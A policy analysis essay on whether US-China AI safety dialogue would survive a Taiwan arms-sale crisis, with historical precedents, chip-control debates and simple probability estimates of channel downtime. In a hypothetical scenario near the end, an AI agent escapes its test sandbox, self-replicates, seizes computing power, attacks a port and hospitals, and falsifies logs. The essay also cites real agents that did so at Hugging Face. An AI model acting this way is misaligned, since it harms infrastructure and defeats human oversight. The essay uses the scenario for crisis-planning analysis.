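Beijing has twice suspended talks on a shared concern because of disputes elsewhere in the relationship. Wang Yi rejected a separate track for climate in 2021, and Beijing suspended the climate talks eleven months later. In 2024 it suspended nuclear consultations over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing may still take the same approach. In September 2026 a source told the South China Morning Post that the revival of military ties and security dialogues depended on American assurances about Taiwan, according to a summary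 by the Chinese news site Guancha. Beijing could easily count AI safety talks as a security dialogue.

Guancha also relays a *Foreign Affairs* argument by Da Wei, director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, that Trump's delay of the $14 billion package removed a source of friction but raised Beijing's expectations. He thinks that if Washington resumes sales, as most observers there expect, Beijing will object strongly, and the dispute could seriously disrupt the whole framework of stable relations that the presidents have been building. If he is right, the delay has made the AI dialogue more fragile, because Beijing might now see approval of the package as a broken understanding, whereas in February it would have been one more arms sale.

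The administration may try to limit Beijing's reaction. According to Guancha's summary, some of Trump's advisers want him to approve a small sale first, and officials might tell Beijing beforehand to avoid surprising it. A warning would reduce Beijing's need to show resolve, but it would further strain Reagan's assurance to Taiwan about consulting Beijing.

Different views of trust are a more general reason to expect China to link AI safety talks to a Taiwan crisis. An essay in China-US Focus argues that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often regard trust as a precondition for cooperation.

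Beijing may also believe that Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory. A halt would do little harm in the short run because the dialogue has no permanent staff or regular flow of data, and Beijing could restart it as quietly as it restarted the climate talks.

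The strongest argument against expecting a suspension is that Beijing now has its own reasons to want the talks. In July 2026 Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai to safety, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) cites the speech as a sign that both governments now treat AI safety as a strategic issue. Beijing also had other reasons to avoid the nuclear talks, so they are a weaker precedent than they seem.

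Bi Dianlong, a commentator on Taiwan affairs, made a different objection when the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, asked him about the Kyodo report. He said that arms sales and worse provocations had never led Beijing to cut off exchanges with the United States at every level. That is true, but Beijing halted eight kinds of contact in August 2022 without cutting off all exchanges, so his point gives little reason to think the AI dialogue would be spared.

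### Why Beijing might keep talking

A Chinese ministry that wanted to stop the AI talks would have to ask Xi to reverse his own decision. He and Trump agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start the dialogue, set it up in September and discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Ng reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that his efforts "will go down in history".

However, Biden and Xi had also personally endorsed the climate envoys' work in 2022, a week before Beijing suspended it. Xi can withdraw such support because of Taiwan, and his personal backing may even make a halt more attractive, since halting talks he had endorsed would show that he is willing to give up something of his own.

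The two governments' shared fear of AI is a better reason to expect the talks to continue. The Chinese government can see that an AI agent might attack a port or a bank without a government ordering it. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing. The essay warns that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argues that only China and the United States can lead an effective response. According to the Los Angeles Times, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both Beijing and Washington in spring 2026.

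Both countries fear collisions at sea, but Beijing still cancelled the meetings on preventing them. Fear of an accident gives a government reason to keep a channel open only if it believes the channel makes the accident less likely, and some Chinese officials believed that military hotlines made accidents more likely.

The AI dialogue also went ahead while Beijing was refusing to host Elbridge Colby. This is the only direct evidence of compartmentalization since the dialogue began, and it is weak, because Beijing lost little by turning Colby away and Washington was holding back the arms that Beijing objected to. The record sale of December 2025 predated the dialogue. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September meeting launched the AI dialogue but left Taiwan unresolved. Ma Chun-wei, of Tamkang University in Taiwan, told the Associated Press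 that neither government wanted a rupture with two more summits due that year, so they would put Taiwan aside "temporarily". The dialogue has therefore not been tested by an ordinary arms sale, let alone a crisis on the scale of 2022.

An arms sale to Taiwan may come before a crisis. In mid-November Zack Cooper said he did not expect a decision on the $14 billion package for at least a month, and perhaps not until after the G20 summit Trump was due to host in December. Fakti's *Expert* quotes him as calling the package "probably the most important issue to watch right now".

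Chinese scholars who want more cooperation may also want to link it to Taiwan. Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Phoenix TV that Washington had been fairly cautious about Taiwan for several months. If the presidents keep meeting and cooperation keeps growing, he said, the Americans will increasingly feel that Taiwan isn't worth sacrificing the relationship for. This gives Beijing a good reason to expand the AI dialogue and to protect it in small disputes. But cooperation can restrain Washington in this way only if Washington believes it could lose that cooperation, which gives Beijing a reason to cut off the AI dialogue in a large dispute.

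Xi seems to think along similar lines. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, described in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, he urged closer coordination on AI safety and warned Trump to avoid major setbacks over Taiwan. He also praised cooperation on drugs and the repatriation of migrants, which Beijing suspended in August 2022 and could suspend again.

### Chip controls as a condition

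The 2024 Geneva meeting suggested that Beijing might demand concessions on chips in exchange for talking about safety. Chinese scholars have since proposed milder terms. Xiao Qian, Da Wei's deputy at Tsinghua, says that progress needs a minimum of mutual confidence and that it would help to avoid "additional rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue". She does not ask Washington to lift existing controls. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, wants exchanges to be reciprocal. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports her as saying that China would not accept a passive role in technology reviews designed by the United States alone.

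Washington soon ignored Xiao's advice and tightened the chip rules on 16 November 2026, eleven days before the date a Taiwanese outlet gave for the next AI session. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The Treasury is Bessent's department, so it helped to tighten the controls while he was preparing the talks. If the session went ahead on time, Beijing was willing to talk despite the new rule.

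It may have had good reasons. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not discussed at the May summit, and Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing them was no longer a top priority for Beijing. China had itself been restricting imports of American chips to make its companies buy from Chinese suppliers. But the American accounts conflict. Fudan University cites a statement that the issue "did come up", and reads the mixed messages as a sign that Washington was torn between selling chips and keeping its lead.

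American analysts disagree about what to do with the controls. McGuire would combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that the United States has enough of a lead to set its own AI rules and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Chinese companies' products, also favours tighter controls. It argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies on both sides will rush out products with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from tighter controls. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. All four positions appear in Domino Theory. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal.

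Mallaby's bargain would give Beijing a stronger reason to keep talking, because Washington could take the chips back if Beijing stopped. But Beijing could also ask for more chips each time it agreed to end a freeze. Washington took the same risk on a smaller scale when it removed the police laboratory from the Entity List in 2023. Triolo's worry is reasonable, but the evidence from 2026 slightly favours McGuire, since the presidents met three days after the November restrictions. The chip dispute will probably limit what the talks achieve more than it affects whether they happen.

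### Four kinds of contact

Beijing could suspend some kinds of contact on AI and keep others. The suspension condition compares signal V plus concession C with loss L plus reputational harm R, and these terms differ for the formal dialogue, the incident channel, technical exchange on testing, and multilateral or unofficial work among experts.

The formal dialogue is the easiest target. Suspending it would make news because the presidents announced it, so V is high. Beijing could hope to win another delay in arms sales, so C is higher than for most channels in 2022. L is small because the two sides have only exchanged views so far. R is larger because Xi has asked other countries to cooperate on AI safety, but Beijing could limit the damage by staying active at the United Nations, as it did on climate.

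The AI dialogue is part of the economic talks, and Beijing would probably want He Lifeng to keep meeting Bessent through a crisis. It left trade off the list of dialogues it cancelled or suspended in 2022. But the two men could drop AI from the agenda and still meet. In a crisis like that of August 2022, there is perhaps a two-in-three chance that Beijing would announce a suspension of the AI dialogue or quietly postpone it.

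Beijing has a stronger reason to keep the incident channel, because a political crisis is when a government most needs to say that an attack was not its own. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tensions rise. But even without suspending the channel, Beijing could fail to answer, as it did in 2001. Silence would send little public signal and do little harm to Beijing's reputation, because outsiders might never hear of it. The channel is therefore likely to stay formally open, but the person at the Chinese end may not have permission to say anything useful.

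Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the agencies responsible for AI, and building a more formal crisis channel later. The contact points may be more likely than the formal channel to keep working in a crisis. During the balloon episode, working-level officials exchanged messages even though China's defence minister refused a call.

Technical exchange barely exists yet. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. Halting it would send only a weak signal, because few people would notice, but China suspended the maritime safety meetings in 2022 even though they were also little noticed. Engineers who work for governments need political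 approval to meet, and they would probably lose it when the formal dialogue stopped. They might also wait longer than the diplomats to regain it, since the maritime safety meetings resumed three months after the defence policy talks.

Multilateral and unofficial talks are the most likely to survive a Taiwan crisis. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and walking out of UN talks would weaken its case. Unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track II, are easier to keep up because neither government has to attend. Brookings' *From Geneva* features R. David Edelman, who by July 2026 had spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Those years include the whole freeze of 2022 to 2024, though his involvement doesn't show that every planned meeting took place.

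These meetings have their own limits. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced systems while governments hold the power to act in a crisis. She also says that Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet, and need to be able to take part without worrying that it will make later travel harder. The United States, meanwhile, distrusts the forum that Beijing is least likely to leave. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, who wrote in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

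### How often a channel would be down

To estimate roughly how much these risks matter, suppose that a channel works for an average of U months between freezes and that a freeze lasts an average of D months. Over a long period, the channel is down for D/(U + D) of the time. For example, if U is 36 and D is 12, the channel is down for 12/48, or 25%, of the time.

If freezes also begin at a constant rate, the chance that one starts within t months is 1 − e^(−t/U). With U at 36 months, the chance over three years is about 63%. It is below 100% because three years is only the average gap, and some gaps are much longer.

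The table shows the same calculation using the freezes from 1989 to 2014, and then using the time Beijing took to resume the defence policy talks after August 2022.

| Basis | U (months) | D (months) | Time down | Freeze starts within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 36 | 12 | 25% | 63% |
| All freezes, medians | 16.5 | 7 | 30% | 89% |
| All freezes, averages | 23.8 | 13.6 | 36% | 78% |
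| Averages without the Tiananmen freeze | 23.8 | 8 | 25% | 78% |
| Averages without the three shortest episodes (1995, 2007, 2011) | 40 | 19.8 | 33% | 59% |
| Round U, with D from the defence policy talks | 36 | 17 | 32% | 63% |

The formulas require averages. Medians would understate the time talks spend suspended, because they ignore how long the longest freezes lasted. They would also overstate the chance of a new freeze, because if freezes start at a constant rate, the median gap between them is only about 69% of the average. The eight historical gaps fit that pattern almost exactly, with a median of 16.5 months and an average of 23.8. But eight gaps are too few to prove much about the rate, and four of the freezes began within four years of each other, which looks more like clustering.

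Estimates of how much of the time talks would be suspended all fall between about a quarter and a little over a third. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share most of their data.

The figures may also be too high for AI, because they describe military contacts and Beijing usually halts only some channels. If half of all freezes reached the AI dialogue, a U of 36 would become 72. The dialogue would be down 14% of the time (12/84), and the chance of a freeze within three years would fall to 39%. The first AI dialogue, however, did much worse than any row in the table. It met in Geneva in May 2024, and no official talks on AI risk followed for 28 months, although Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, says that the meeting made AI "a standing item" in talks between the governments.

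The second dialogue was also late, which shows that a channel can be unavailable for months without anyone suspending it. After the May summit, Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but the officials did not discuss AI until 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the summit.

### When incidents cluster in crises

AI incidents are probably more likely during a confrontation over Taiwan, so a channel that is down 25% of the time because of such confrontations would be unavailable for more than 25% of incidents. Both governments would run more cyber operations, and their commanders might give AI systems more freedom in order to act faster. Both governments would also be more suspicious, so an intrusion that they would treat as a crime or an accident in a quiet month could become an international incident.

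Suppose the channel is down for a share f of the time, and serious incidents are k times as frequent then as at other times. The share of incidents that occur while it is down is kf/(kf + 1 − f). If f is 25%, this share is 40% if incidents are twice as frequent during a freeze, and 50% if they are three times as frequent. If f is 36%, roughly the historical average, and incidents are three times as frequent, the share is about 63%.

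Nobody has measured k, and it could be below 1, because a government that feared an accident might order its agencies and companies to pause risky tests during a crisis. But another reason to expect a high value is that an incident can itself cause a freeze. China suspended the cyber working group in 2014 because of American indictments over hacking, and an AI attack that one side blamed on the other could likewise close the channel when both needed it.

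### An agent at large during a freeze

Kitsch Liao told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The scenario below is invented, though parts of it are based on the incidents of 2026.

Suppose Trump releases the $14 billion package. Beijing suspends the AI dialogue and the defence policy talks, and the PLA begins exercises around Taiwan. In the second week, an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for security flaws. The agent escapes its test environment, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and breaks into other systems to find more computing power. One of those systems belongs to a port in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan. From there the agent reaches a group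 of American hospitals, and the port and the hospitals lose their scheduling systems.

Chinese investigators find that someone using American servers has disabled a port opposite Taiwan during a military exercise. American investigators trace the attack on the hospitals to a network in Fujian. Each side now has real evidence against the other. The agent has also falsified logs, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Only the company has the records that would explain both intrusions, and it may need days to recognise its own agent. The American government could find out even later if no law requires the company to report the problem.

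Once American officials knew of the escape, they could use a working incident channel to tell their Chinese counterparts within hours what had got out, how to recognise it and how to block it. Chinese engineers could check part of the message against the port's own records. Without that check, an assurance that the attack was an accident would be weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

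During the freeze, the two governments would have to use other routes. If Beijing behaved as it did in 2022, the embassies, foreign ministers and presidents could still talk, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could telephone Vice Premier He Lifeng, who would then have to find a Chinese agency able to act on a technical warning and persuade it to trust the Americans' one. A call between the presidents might take days to arrange. Unofficial experts could pass on messages, but Chinese officials might not know whether the American government had sent them.

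Some help would not depend on either government. Xiao reports that an open-source model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped contain the agent that got into Hugging Face. Defenders can use an open-source model without anyone's cooperation. Even during a freeze, the American company or the White House could also publish a warning to everyone at once. The company might hesitate, because the details could help criminals copy the agent, and Chinese officials might take the warning for propaganda.

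A delay of two or three days is plausible, but this is only a guess. Meanwhile, China might block traffic from American cloud companies or disable the servers it believed were attacking the port. If those servers also ran services for other American customers, this would look to Washington like a second Chinese attack. Liao says that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, which would leave less time for a warning to arrive. None of this makes war likely, since both governments would still have to choose to escalate, but they would be making that choice with false beliefs about who had attacked whom.

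If the agent had come from a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have to reopen a channel it had just closed to admit an embarrassing failure, and it might well wait. American officials might not believe Beijing's account, because Bessent was already warning in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times.

### If Washington stops the talks

The United States could also halt the dialogue. It imposed the longest freeze of military contacts on record, postponed Blinken's trip over the balloon, and let the first AI dialogue lapse in 2025. If the PLA fired missiles near Taiwan again, members of Congress would ask why Bessent was discussing AI with China that week, and the administration might cancel the meeting because of how it would look, the same reason Blinken's trip was postponed.

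A dispute about AI itself could also lead to a suspension. The Los Angeles Times reported that in April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models, but did not accuse Beijing of approving them. Bessent later raised the idea of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xiao. Cooper expects Congress to pass several bills restricting exports related to chipmaking. If prosecutors charged Chinese officials with stealing a model, either government could suspend the AI talks, as China suspended a dialogue after the 2014 indictments.

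Washington would lose information by suspending the talks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, says that talks are how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI, and that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand the other's weaknesses. She spoke at an Asia Society event described in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Her argument will appeal to American officials who see AI as a race, but it may alarm Chinese officials, who would hear that Americans value the dialogue partly as a source of intelligence.

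A halt is more likely because either government can stop the talks. If Beijing stopped them once every 36 months on average and Washington once every 72, independently of each other, the average time between halts would fall from 36 months to 24, and the chance of a halt within three years would rise from 63% to 78%. Their decisions are not independent, however, because a Taiwan crisis would push both governments in the same direction at once.

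The dialogue could also end without a crisis. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next administration might lose interest in the talks. His own administration lost interest in the AI talks it inherited and never announced that they were over.
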